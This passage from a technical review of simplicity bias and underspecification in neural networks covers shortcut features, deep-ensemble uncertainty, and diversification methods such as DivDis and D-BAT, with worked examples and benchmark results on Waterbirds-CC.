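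Artificial data removes this complication. In one dataset, each input was a list of 50 numbers, any of which was enough to determine the label. A single threshold on the first number separated the classes, while each of the others required four thresholds because the classes alternated in five bands. The networks used only the first number, and in a larger version they did so even with 249 banded numbers available. When Shah and colleagues removed the first number, networks trained on the same amount of data learned to use the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

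Changing the optimizer, the regularisation or the scale of the initial weights made no difference. Starting from a network that already used banded numbers helped somewhat, since it still partly used them after further training, alongside the simple solution. But a developer can only start this way if she already knows which alternative she is looking for.

Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles, which combine the predictions of several independently trained networks. In one dataset, the simple number gave the right label only 75% of the time, while the banded numbers always gave it. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75% because every member used the simple number and made the same mistakes. In another dataset, where all the numbers were equally simple, different seeds led to different features, and ensembles of 5 and 10 improved on a single network by roughly 15% and 20%.

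Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" had no general, rigorous definition, so researchers demonstrated simplicity bias on artificial datasets like these, where features were easy to define. The paper defines features for networks with one hidden layer and establishes the bias there. Ordinary photographs do not divide into two clean halves, so the experiments on artificial datasets show that simplicity bias can be this extreme but not how often it is.

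### The weight that the data cannot change

Bayes' rule gives another way to see why more runs may not help. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and training data D,

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after seeing the data, and the last factor is the odds before seeing it. If h₁ ("the label names the digit") and h₂ ("the label names the vehicle") both fit every label perfectly, the middle factor is 1. The odds after training then equal the prior odds, and adding more images of the same kind would not change them.

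For a neural network, the architecture and the optimizer act as the prior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) defines the probability that an optimizer, starting from random weights, ends at a particular function with no training errors. This probability measures the size of the function's basin of attraction, roughly the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes an idealised version of training that samples weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability. The chance of ending in a given minimum then depends on the total probability of the region around it, so if two minima fit the data equally well, more runs end in the broader one.

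Suppose each training run has a 0.99 probability of ending at the simple hypothesis. Ten independent runs will all end there with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so the developer has about a 90% chance of never seeing the alternative. The number of runs she would need to see it grows quickly as the alternative becomes rarer.

| Chance that one run finds the alternative | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
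| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

With these numbers, ten matching runs should barely change her mind. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the data settled the matter or that the data left two hypotheses open and training finds the simple one 99% of the time. Ten matching runs are certain in the first case and have a probability of 0.904 in the second, so her confidence that the data settled the matter should rise from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.904), or about 52.5%. If training found the two hypotheses equally often, ten matching runs would have a probability of only about 0.002, and her confidence should rise to 99.8%. Agreement between runs is therefore good evidence against an alternative only if training would find that alternative easily.

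The 0.99 figure describes the training procedure, not the probability that the developer meant the digit. Lee and colleagues argue that the training data gives no sufficient reason to prefer any member of the near-optimal set, so a person's beliefs should cover the set as fully as possible. Taken literally, this recommendation is too permissive, because a flexible network's set also contains functions that fit the training distribution and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Generalising at all requires some preference for simple functions, but nothing guarantees that a network's bias matches the developer's preference.

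### What a deep ensemble's disagreement detects

Retraining with new seeds is also a standard way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the usual method, which trains several networks on the whole dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averages their predicted probabilities.

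Its uncertainty has two parts, both measured with entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all answers are equally likely:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

Suppose two networks classify an image of a cow on sand. If each gives "cow" and "camel" a 50% chance, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from uncertainty within each network. If one gives "cow" a 100% chance and the other gives "camel" a 100% chance, the average is again 50:50 with an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement between the networks. If both give "camel" a 100% chance, the uncertainty and the disagreement are both zero, even though the answer is wrong.

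The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that deep ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, although the advantage shrinks once the individual members are properly calibrated. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried several ways of making the members of a language-model ensemble more diverse, but none of the resulting ensembles predicted unfamiliar text better than a plain one. This does not show that the plain ensembles covered the alternatives, since the modified ensembles could have missed the same ones.

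The disagreement measures sensitivity to the seed. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) attributes it to random initialisation, and notes that reprocessing the members' predictions afterwards does not add another source of variation. Drawing many answers from one language model produces even less variation, because the weights stay the same. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which calibrated confidence requires counting the wrong predictions that are still compatible with the dataset. Ten networks that all use the digit contribute only one such prediction between them.

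The problem also occurs outside artificial images. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained copies of graph-processing networks learned very similar functions. The copies' predictions stayed similar even when the inputs shifted and their errors grew, and combining the copies improved a standard measure of predictive quality by less than 3%.

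### Confident conflict on uncoloured zeros

*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) found that networks trained on a shortcut sometimes disagree with one another almost completely, even though simplicity bias suggests they should agree.

Wimmer and colleagues grouped the MNIST digits 1 to 9 into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and trained ensembles of networks on 10,000 images. In some versions they coloured whole images red, green or blue according to the class, and in others they coloured only a single pixel in the corner. The colour appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. Each ensemble had three small networks, which differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training and were not rewarded for disagreeing. The researchers then showed the networks uncoloured images of the digit 0, which was not in the training data and belongs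 to none of the classes.

The table also gives accuracy on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9 after 25 passes through the training data. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Colour in training | Accuracy on uncoloured 1–9 | Behaviour on uncoloured zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | varying doubt and disagreement |
| Whole image, 50% | 95% | some increase in conflict |
| Whole image, 95% | 67% | mostly confident conflict |
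| Whole image, 100% | 41% | almost complete confident conflict |
| One pixel, 50% | 87% | similar to no colour |
| One pixel, 95% | 67% | conflict, but weaker |
| One pixel, 100% | 68% | conflict, then more agreement later in training |

The three networks each predicted a different class with near certainty under strong whole-image colour. Ensembles of five gave a similar result. These results come from the least confident 20% of predictions, so they are weaker evidence about the rest of the test images.

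Wimmer and colleagues interpret the conflict as a sign of shortcuts. Only one mapping from image to class is correct, so if several confident hypotheses conflict, at most one can be right and the others must rely on spurious patterns. They add that agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts, because all the members could rely on the same one.

Wimmer and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in the 100% case to networks that relied on colour and learned little about shape. The conflict therefore does not show that one network had learned colour and another shape. An uncoloured zero lacks the cue these networks need, so their answers may depend on their random initialisation. On a red zero, three networks that use colour would probably all answer "1–3" with confidence. That would be more dangerous for a developer. It resembles Shah and colleagues' scrambled digits, where the cue was present but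 misleading. Disagreement in a plain ensemble can therefore warn that a familiar cue is missing without revealing any alternative to it.

### When the simplest function is the intended one

Defenders of simplicity bias can reply that it is a large part of why neural networks generalise at all, and that the simple function is often the one the developer wanted. When it is, ten training runs that all learn that function have all produced correct models.

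Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when this should happen. They treat learning as compression, in which the preferred model p minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

A model's total description length is L(p) + N × D(p), where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. Suppose a rule based on shape takes 900 more bits to describe than one based on colour but needs 0.3 fewer bits per label. The shape rule has the shorter total beyond 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples. If colour predicts the label as well as shape does, as in completely correlated data, the colour rule's total stays shorter however many examples are added.

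The formula also describes a case in which simplicity bias helps. Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell small digits from large ones, and added watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did but took many examples to learn. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied mainly on the digit. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, so a larger dataset made them less robust. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. But the theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, while real networks moved between features gradually.

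The strength of a feature matters too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simplified network to start learning a spurious feature faster than the intended one:

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and intended features, and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. At α = 0.9, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended one. In completely correlated data, α is 1, so it only has to be stronger.

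The optimizer can also change the outcome. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, with Muon, a newer optimizer, on images of digits with a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent did better because it favours the dominant feature, which was the digit. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

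So the reply holds when the intended function is the easiest to learn with the particular network, optimizer and dataset. Agreement between runs cannot show that it is. All four of Shah and colleagues' networks would have been right if the researchers had wanted a digit reader and wrong if they had wanted a truck detector, but the test scores and agreement would have been the same either way.

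## How can models be trained to agree on the data and disagree elsewhere?

New random seeds usually lead training back to the same easy hypothesis, so a developer who wants to see the alternatives has to change what training optimises. In diverse-hypothesis training, she trains several predictors on the same labelled data and adds a penalty for similarity between them:

total loss = Σᵢ error(fᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ similarity(fᵢ, fⱼ)

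Here fᵢ is the i-th predictor, error(fᵢ) is its loss on the labelled data, and λ (lambda) sets the weight given to similarity. The first sum keeps every predictor in or near the near-optimal set, and the second pushes them apart within it. The main methods differ in how they measure similarity and on which inputs, and these choices largely determine which alternatives they can find.

### DivDis: answers that reveal nothing about each other

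Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis (short for "Diversify and Disambiguate"), uses one neural network with several heads. A head is a final layer that turns the features computed by the rest of the network (the backbone) into an answer, so a network with two heads gives two answers to every input. The developer supplies the labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from the setting where she expects to use the model. For the animal classifier, these target inputs could be photographs from a new region, where some cows stand on sand and some camels on grass.

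The near-optimal set can contain infinitely many functions, but the target inputs make the search manageable. Lee and colleagues count two functions as the same hypothesis if they give the same answer to every target input, so with n target inputs and two possible answers, there are at most 2ⁿ hypotheses. Grouping functions this way also limits what the method can find. If the target set has cows on sand but no camels on grass, the four predictors that fit the severe cow data count as only two hypotheses, because only their answers about cows on sand can distinguish them.

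The obvious way to push the heads apart is to reward them for giving different answers. Lee and colleagues rejected this, because a head that reverses all of another head's answers disagrees with it completely while relying on the same features. They penalise mutual information instead, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σₐ Σ_b p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b)) ]

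Here p(a, b) is the share of target inputs on which head i predicts a and head j predicts b, pᵢ(a) is the share on which head i predicts a, and pⱼ(b) is the share on which head j predicts b. If the two heads' predictions are statistically independent, p(a, b) equals pᵢ(a)pⱼ(b), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is 0 bits.

The table shows how this works on four target photographs, with 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel". It compares a head that uses the animal with three possible partners.

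| Photograph | Uses the animal | Uses the ground | Identical copy | Exact opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Camel on grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Camel on sand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disagreements with the animal head | – | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Mutual information with the animal head | – | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When the animal head is paired with the ground head, each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once, so p(a, b) = 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2 and the heads share 0 bits. With an identical copy, only (1, 1) and (0, 0) occur, each half the time, which gives 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. With the exact opposite, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur, each half the time, which also gives 1 bit, because the animal head's answer determines the opposite head's. Rewarding disagreement would therefore select the opposite head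 over the ground head, whereas minimising mutual information selects the ground head, which has found a second feature.

A head can also reach 0 bits by giving up. If it answers "cow" to every target photograph, its answers reveal nothing about any other head's. To discourage this, DivDis has an optional third term, which compares the overall mix of a head's answers on the target inputs, pᵢ, with a mix p(y) that the developer expects:

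R(fᵢ) = Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂ [ pᵢ(a) / p(y = a) ]

If she expects half cows and half camels, a head that always answers "cow" pays 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit, and a head that answers "cow" half the time pays nothing. She can copy p(y) from the training labels if she expects a similar mix in deployment. The full objective is

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

where L(fᵢ) is head i's cross-entropy on the labelled data, the standard loss for classifiers, which is low when the head gives the correct label a high probability. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other two terms. Each training step then goes as follows:

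1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and a batch of target inputs, and run both through the backbone and all the heads.
2. Compute each head's cross-entropy on the labelled batch.
3. Estimate pᵢ(a) and p(a, b) from the target batch. Heads return probabilities, so p(a, b) is the average of head i's probability for a times head j's probability for b.
4. Compute the mutual information for every pair of heads and the third term for every head.
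5. Add everything up with its weight, and adjust the backbone and the heads to lower the total.

Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one because the network processes two batches. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most experiments. They usually set λ₁ to 10, but used 1,000 for a task with pairs of sentences.

Because the heads return probabilities, there is another useless solution that the third term does not rule out. A head that gives every target photograph a 50% chance of being a cow has the right overall mix and 0 bits of mutual information with any other head. This works only if the network can tell target photographs from training ones, since the head must still be confident about cows on grass in the labelled data. If the target set includes similar photographs of cows on grass, the head must be confident about those as well. In the four-photograph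 example, a head that gave 50% only to the two unfamiliar photographs would still share about 0.19 bits with the animal head, so it could lower the loss by disagreeing.

Lee and colleagues observed the method during training on points in a plane. The training data came from two opposite quadrants, so either coordinate predicted the label, and the target points came from all four quadrants. Both heads first learned roughly the function that ordinary training would have found. Then, as the mutual information fell, one head came to rely on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical one. Simplicity bias still influenced training, but only one head could keep the simplest solution.

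### D-BAT: contradicting the previous model

At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in *Agree to Disagree*. They derived the method from a worst-case argument, and it rewards disagreement, an approach that Lee and colleagues had rejected.

Suppose h₁ is a model that fits the training data. Let L(h₁, h₂) be the average loss from comparing the answers of h₁ and h₂ on unfamiliar inputs, and let h* be a model that answers correctly there. Nobody knows h*, so nobody can compute the error L(h₁, h*). But suppose h* also fits the training data. It then belongs to H, the set of models with the lowest possible training loss, and the error of h₁ cannot exceed its disagreement with whichever member of H contradicts it most:

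L(h₁, h*) ≤ max over h₂ in H of L(h₁, h₂)

The right-hand side is a version of generalized discrepancy, a quantity from domain adaptation theory, which studies how models transfer from one data source to another. The usual version takes the maximum over every model in the class, but Pagliardini and colleagues take it only over models that fit the training data, which makes the bound tighter. If h₁ uses the ground, for instance, H also contains the animal predictor, which disagrees with h₁ on every cow on sand, so the bound allows for h₁ being wrong about all of them.

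A model h₂ that attains the maximum is therefore worth having, both as a measure of how wrong h₁ might be and as an alternative to it. To find one, Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the strict requirement that h₂ belong to H with an ordinary training loss, and replaced "maximise disagreement" with "minimise agreement":

minimise over h₂: Σ loss(h₂(x), y) + α Σ A(h₁, h₂, x̃)

The first sum runs over labelled examples (x, y) and the second over unlabelled inputs x̃. The weight α (alpha) sets the strength of the second sum. For two classes, 0 and 1, the agreement term is

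A(h₁, h₂, x̃) = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to class 0 on x̃, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For example, if h₁ gives "cow" a 90% chance, the penalty on h₂ (using natural logarithms) is:

| Probability of "cow" from h₂ | Chance that the answers differ | Penalty |
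| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.20 |

D-BAT trains the models one after another. The first is trained in the ordinary way, and its weights are then frozen. The second starts from new random weights and, at each step, learns to fit labelled examples and to disagree with the first model on unlabelled inputs. Each later model is penalized for its average agreement with all the earlier ones.

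The models can be trained together, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable and advise against it. In their test on points in a plane, the two models trained together were diverse but needlessly complicated, and neither was the simple solution that ordinary training finds. A developer who doesn't know which features are spurious would want to keep that solution, since it may be the right one.

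With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one model considers most likely and groups the rest together, so its loss depends on whether the other model avoids that class, but not on which class it predicts instead. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) proposes a different loss, called disagreement cross-entropy, which trains a classifier to avoid a given label and spread its probability evenly over the others. With the labels cow, camel and horse, a model trained to avoid "cow" would move towards 50% camel and 50% horse.

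With only two classes, it is also impossible for more than two models to all contradict one another. If the first model is certain that a photograph shows a cow and the second is certain that it shows a camel, a third cannot contradict both, and the agreement term is lowest when the third gives each answer a 50% chance. Minimizing mutual information does not have this limit. If animal, ground and weather vary independently in the target photographs, three heads that each use a different one of them have zero mutual information in every pair.

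### Independence or contradiction?

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simple case. Two yes-or-no features, such as colour and shape, always match the label in training, and the first model uses colour alone. The unlabelled inputs are the two combinations missing from the training data. The second model has to contradict the first on both, so the only function it can learn is one that classifies by shape.

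The proof works because the training data leaves only two combinations of animal and ground open. The result changes if the weather also matches the label perfectly, because six of the eight combinations of animal, ground and weather are then open. Suppose the first model uses the animal. The second could use the ground, or it could repeat the first model's answers on the two combinations in the training data and reverse them on the other six.

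| Compared with the model that uses the animal | Uses the ground | Mere opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictions on the six unseen combinations | 4 | 6 |
| Mutual information over all eight combinations | 0 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Mutual information over the six unseen ones | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |

D-BAT's agreement term favors a model that simply gives the opposite answers to the first and has learned nothing about the ground or the weather, while mutual information favors the model that uses the ground. In practice, D-BAT may still find the model that uses the ground, because the opposite is a more complicated function and gradient training tends to avoid complicated functions. Pagliardini and colleagues write that they want diverse yet simple hypotheses, so the bias toward simple functions that keeps ordinary training from finding the alternatives helps D-BAT choose a sensible one.

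This help disappears if the unlabelled inputs are easy to recognise. If they all come from a different camera, a network can learn "use the animal, but reverse the answer for pictures from this camera". Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when telling the unlabelled inputs from the training data is easier than learning a new feature. One reason they give for the best α ranging from 1 down to 0.000001 across their experiments is that large networks learn such shortcuts more readily. A large α is also harmful when the unlabelled inputs resemble the training data, because the first model may be right about most of them and the second would have to be wrong to contradict it.

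They also criticised DivDis, arguing that mutual information is theoretically the wrong measure. On the points in a plane, they fixed one model that used a single coordinate, then looked for a second model to pair with it. Minimising mutual information gave a diagonal boundary that mixed both coordinates, whereas maximising disagreement gave the model that used the other coordinate.

However, their unlabelled points came only from the two quadrants left out of training, while Lee and colleagues' target set covered all four. This difference explains the conflicting results. Suppose a share q of the target photographs are ambiguous (cows on sand and camels on grass, in equal numbers) and the rest are familiar. The animal head and the ground head disagree on only the ambiguous photographs, so their mutual information is 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

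| Ambiguous share of the target set | Mutual information between the animal and ground heads |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

When ambiguous photographs make up at most 50% of the target set, disagreeing on more of them always lowers the mutual information, so DivDis encourages disagreement as D-BAT does. Above 50%, the heads have to agree on some ambiguous photographs to stay independent, and at 100% DivDis penalises the animal and ground heads as heavily as two identical copies. A developer who uses DivDis should therefore include familiar inputs in the target set, not just strange ones. With D-BAT, the developer should mostly leave familiar inputs out, because contradicting a good model on them only does harm.

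D-BAT can compute its agreement term on a small batch because the term is a sum over individual inputs. Mutual information depends on how often each pair of answers occurs, so a reliable estimate needs many inputs.

D-BAT's unlabelled inputs don't have to come from the deployment setting, but they do need to combine features in ways that the training data doesn't. In one experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained on digits paired with cars or trucks, and used digits paired with other objects, such as frogs and cats, as the unlabelled set. The researchers also tried to do without a separate set by searching near each training example for a small change that would make the two models disagree. This worked for points in a plane but not for images, because deep networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that the search almost always finds one that causes disagreement without revealing a new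 feature.

### Models that respond to different features

A year before DivDis and D-BAT, *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that compares models' input gradients on the training inputs, so it needs no unlabelled data. A model's input gradient at a point has one number for each part of the input, showing how fast the model's output would change if that part changed slightly. If two models use different features, their gradients should have large numbers for different parts of the input.

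The method trains a collection of small classifiers g₁, g₂, …, gₙ on features h, which either come from a shared feature extractor or are simply the raw input. Its similarity measure for two classifiers is the dot product of their gradients:

δ(gᵢ, gⱼ) = ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, taken here for the class to which the classifier gives the highest score. A dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The objective adds the dot products to the ordinary training losses:

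Σᵢ error(gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ δ(gᵢ, gⱼ) at hᵏ

where hᵏ holds the features of training example k. All the classifiers train in parallel, from different starting weights so that they do not all receive the same push.

Teney and colleagues explain why a penalty at the training points should affect answers elsewhere. Near a training point h₀, a smooth classifier's output is approximately

gᵢ(h) ≈ gᵢ(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇gᵢ(h₀)

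Classifiers that fit the labels have about the same first term. If their gradients differ, their second terms differ too, and the gap widens with distance from h₀. For example, suppose each photograph is described by two numbers, one for the animal and one for the ground, and a positive output means "cow" while a negative one means "camel". Two classifiers both output 3 for a cow on grass. The animal classifier has gradient (1, 0) and the ground classifier has gradient (0, 1), so their dot product is 0. Replacing the grass with sand lowers the second number by 4. The animal classifier still outputs 3, but the ground classifier now outputs −1. The approximation is reliable only for small changes, so it gives a reason to expect disagreement far from h₀ but doesn't guarantee it.

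Pushing the networks' weights apart would not have the same effect, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering a network's internal units changes its list of weights but not its outputs.

Different gradients do not guarantee different features either. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that two networks can have perpendicular gradients and still encode identical information. For example, two networks that both identify digits might recognise a zero from different pixels, one using its left side and the other its right. This may be why the method needs many classifiers before some of them stop relying on the easiest feature. Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 and found that collections of more than 64 seemed to help, though without any guarantee that a robust classifier would appear. They also warn that the right number is hard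 to choose, since too few classifiers may mix robust and spurious features and too many may each learn only part of the robust solution.

### Keeping to changes that can really happen

In their 2022 paper, Teney and colleagues reduced the number of models by limiting which differences between gradients count. They began with a precise definition of independence. Add a little random noise to an input x. Two models are locally independent at x if their outputs on the noisy copies are statistically independent. For very small noise, the mutual information between the outputs is

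−½ ln(1 − cos² θ)

where θ (theta) is the angle between the two input gradients and ln is the natural logarithm. This is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and grows as they line up. The method therefore penalises cos² θ for every pair of models at every training point. DivDis also aims for zero mutual information, but measures it across a whole set of target inputs, whereas this method measures it in the immediate surroundings of each training example.

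Squaring the cosine also gives exactly opposite gradients a score of 1, the same as identical ones. The 2021 penalty uses the dot product, which is negative for opposite gradients, so it scores them as even more different than perpendicular ones. The two papers thus differ in much the same way as D-BAT and DivDis. The cosine also does not depend on the length of the gradients, so models cannot reduce the penalty just by making their outputs less sensitive to everything, as they can with a dot product.

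The remaining difficulty is that most directions in the space of possible images are meaningless, because natural photographs occupy only a small part of that space (the data manifold). Suppose each input has three numbers and the third is always 0 in natural photographs. One model has the gradient (1, 0, 1) and another has (1, 0, −1). The dot product of these gradients is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the models count as fully independent. But on natural photographs both models respond only to the first number, so they satisfy the constraint and still give the same answers.

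To prevent this, Teney and colleagues first learn an approximation of the manifold from unlabelled examples, ideally ones like those expected in deployment. They use either principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions in which the data varies most, or a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress inputs and can also capture curved shapes. This gives a function proj that removes the part of a gradient pointing away from the manifold. The on-manifold loss is the squared length of the part removed:

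M(f) = ‖ proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x) ‖²

In the example, proj turns both gradients into (1, 0, 0), and each model pays a loss of 1. Once they have removed the useless third number to avoid this loss, their gradients are identical, and the independence penalty forces one of them to start using the second number. The full objective averages three terms over models and sums them over training examples:

prediction loss + λ_indep × cos² θ for each pair + λ_manifold × M for each model

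In images made of four tiles, each of which predicted the label, the independence penalty alone produced models that relied on one or a few pixels. It needed far more than 32 models to find anything outside the easiest tile. With the on-manifold loss, four models were enough to cover all four tiles.

The manifold's dimension also limits how many models are worth training, because the number of mutually perpendicular gradients cannot exceed it. Teney and colleagues estimated this dimension at about 24 for the tiled images, and the method failed above that number, as expected. They suggest measuring how underspecified a task is by counting the models that reach a low prediction loss under the constraints, but they left testing this to future work.

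After training, the method drops both constraints and fine-tunes each model to recover lost accuracy. To keep the models from drifting back to the same feature, it fine-tunes each one on its own masked copy of the data. A pixel keeps its original value only in the copy for the model with the largest gradient at that pixel. In the other copies, it is replaced with values from other random images. Someone with information about which models are robust can then train one new model on the pixels that several of the robust ones used.

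### What each method needs

| | DivDis | D-BAT | Gradient alignment (2021) | Independence on the manifold (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models count as different if | their answers are independent across the target set | they contradict each other on each unlabelled input | their outputs respond differently to small changes | their outputs respond independently to small natural changes |
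| Unlabelled inputs | yes, from the target setting | yes, but possibly from elsewhere | none | yes, to learn the manifold |
| Number of models in the experiments | usually 2, up to 20 | 2 to 5 | 8 to 96 | usually 4 to 24 |
| Shared features | yes, trained with the heads | none | optional | optional, but only if frozen |

The last row matters for large models, because training a full network for every hypothesis takes a lot of compute. DivDis can train a shared backbone because its penalty depends only on the final predictions. Gradient penalties cannot safely be used to train a shared backbone, because training could copy one feature into several channels (positions in the list of features), with each classifier using a different copy. The classifiers' gradients would then be perpendicular even though they all use the same information. Freezing the backbone prevents this copying, but if the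 backbone has already discarded the harder feature, as Pagliardini and colleagues warn, no classifier on top can recover it.

The gradient methods need especially little compute when the models are linear classifiers on frozen features. A linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector, so the independence constraint only requires the classifiers' weight vectors to be perpendicular.

The choice between comparing answers and comparing gradients also depends on what the developer knows about deployment. If she has target inputs, she can look for hypotheses that differ in situations she expects to meet. The 2021 method doesn't need target inputs, but it explores every direction equally, including many she doesn't care about. The on-manifold version is in between, because it uses unlabelled inputs to define which changes are natural but doesn't require the models to disagree on any particular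 input.

### Variants from 2024 to 2026

More recent methods mostly keep the basic approach but change the inputs on which the models must disagree. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) starts from D-BAT's objective for models trained in parallel and removes the need for a separate set of unfamiliar inputs.

*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) applies the idea to semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Some of the unlabelled examples may belong to none of the known classes, and learning from them can do harm. The method trains several heads, each partly on its own guesses about the unlabelled data, and adds a term that makes them develop different biases. If the heads then disagree on an example, it is probably an outlier. The method is meant to find these outliers, whereas DivDis is meant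 to find different meanings of the labels.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also uses disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs, in this case satellite images of land. The researchers freeze the trained backbone of a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses to save energy, and attach five small heads. Heads trained in the ordinary way can end up giving nearly the same answers because they share the same features, labels and objective, a problem the researchers call "diversity collapse".

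Their remedy creates the unfamiliar inputs by blurring training images. At each step, every image in the batch has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the correct labels from the clean images and learn to differ on the blurred ones:

loss = cross-entropy on clean images − 0.3 × D on blurred images

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each head's probabilities are from the average across all heads. It equals the disagreement term in the entropy formula for deep ensembles, so this method directly increases a quantity that is only measured in an ordinary ensemble. Like D-BAT, the method scores exactly opposite predictions as the most different.

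Anumasa and colleagues chose blur after testing nine altered versions of the images on five independently trained networks. The entropy of the networks' average prediction was 0.076 on clean images, 0.104 on rotated images, 0.650 on noisy images, and 0.752 on strongly blurred images. Strong blur also made the networks disagree more with one another. Blur removes fine texture but keeps the main colours and layout, whereas noise can badly distort an image.

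This procedure is convenient because it needs no outside data, but it is a poor way to find hypotheses that ordinary training misses, because it selects inputs on which independently trained networks already disagree. Shah and colleagues' networks were confident and unanimous on images with a scrambled digit, so this procedure would have missed the inputs that separate the digit from the photograph. Blurring also leaves features in their familiar combinations. A blurred image of a cow on grass still shows both the cow and the grass, so heads can disagree about it without having learned to tell the animal from the ground.

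## How well do these methods work, and when do they fail?

In tests from 2022, models trained to disagree often recovered a feature that ordinary training had ignored, even when the features were completely correlated in the training data. In later tests, this success depended heavily on the unlabelled inputs, the network and its pretraining.

### Waterbirds on land

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a bird on the wrong background. Lee and colleagues removed these images so that the background predicted the label perfectly, and called the result Waterbirds-CC. Their unlabelled target inputs came from the original validation set, which still had waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

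A model that uses only the background can score fairly well on average and still get nearly every waterbird on land wrong. Researchers therefore reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
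| JTT | 26.5% |
| Gradient alignment (2021), two models | 33.4% |
| Plain ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble of two, with DivDis's selection step | 36.0% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| DivDis, two heads | 82.4% |

JTT ("Just Train Twice") and Group DRO both give extra weight to the training examples that a model handles badly. Both methods need some examples that break the spurious pattern, and Waterbirds-CC has none.

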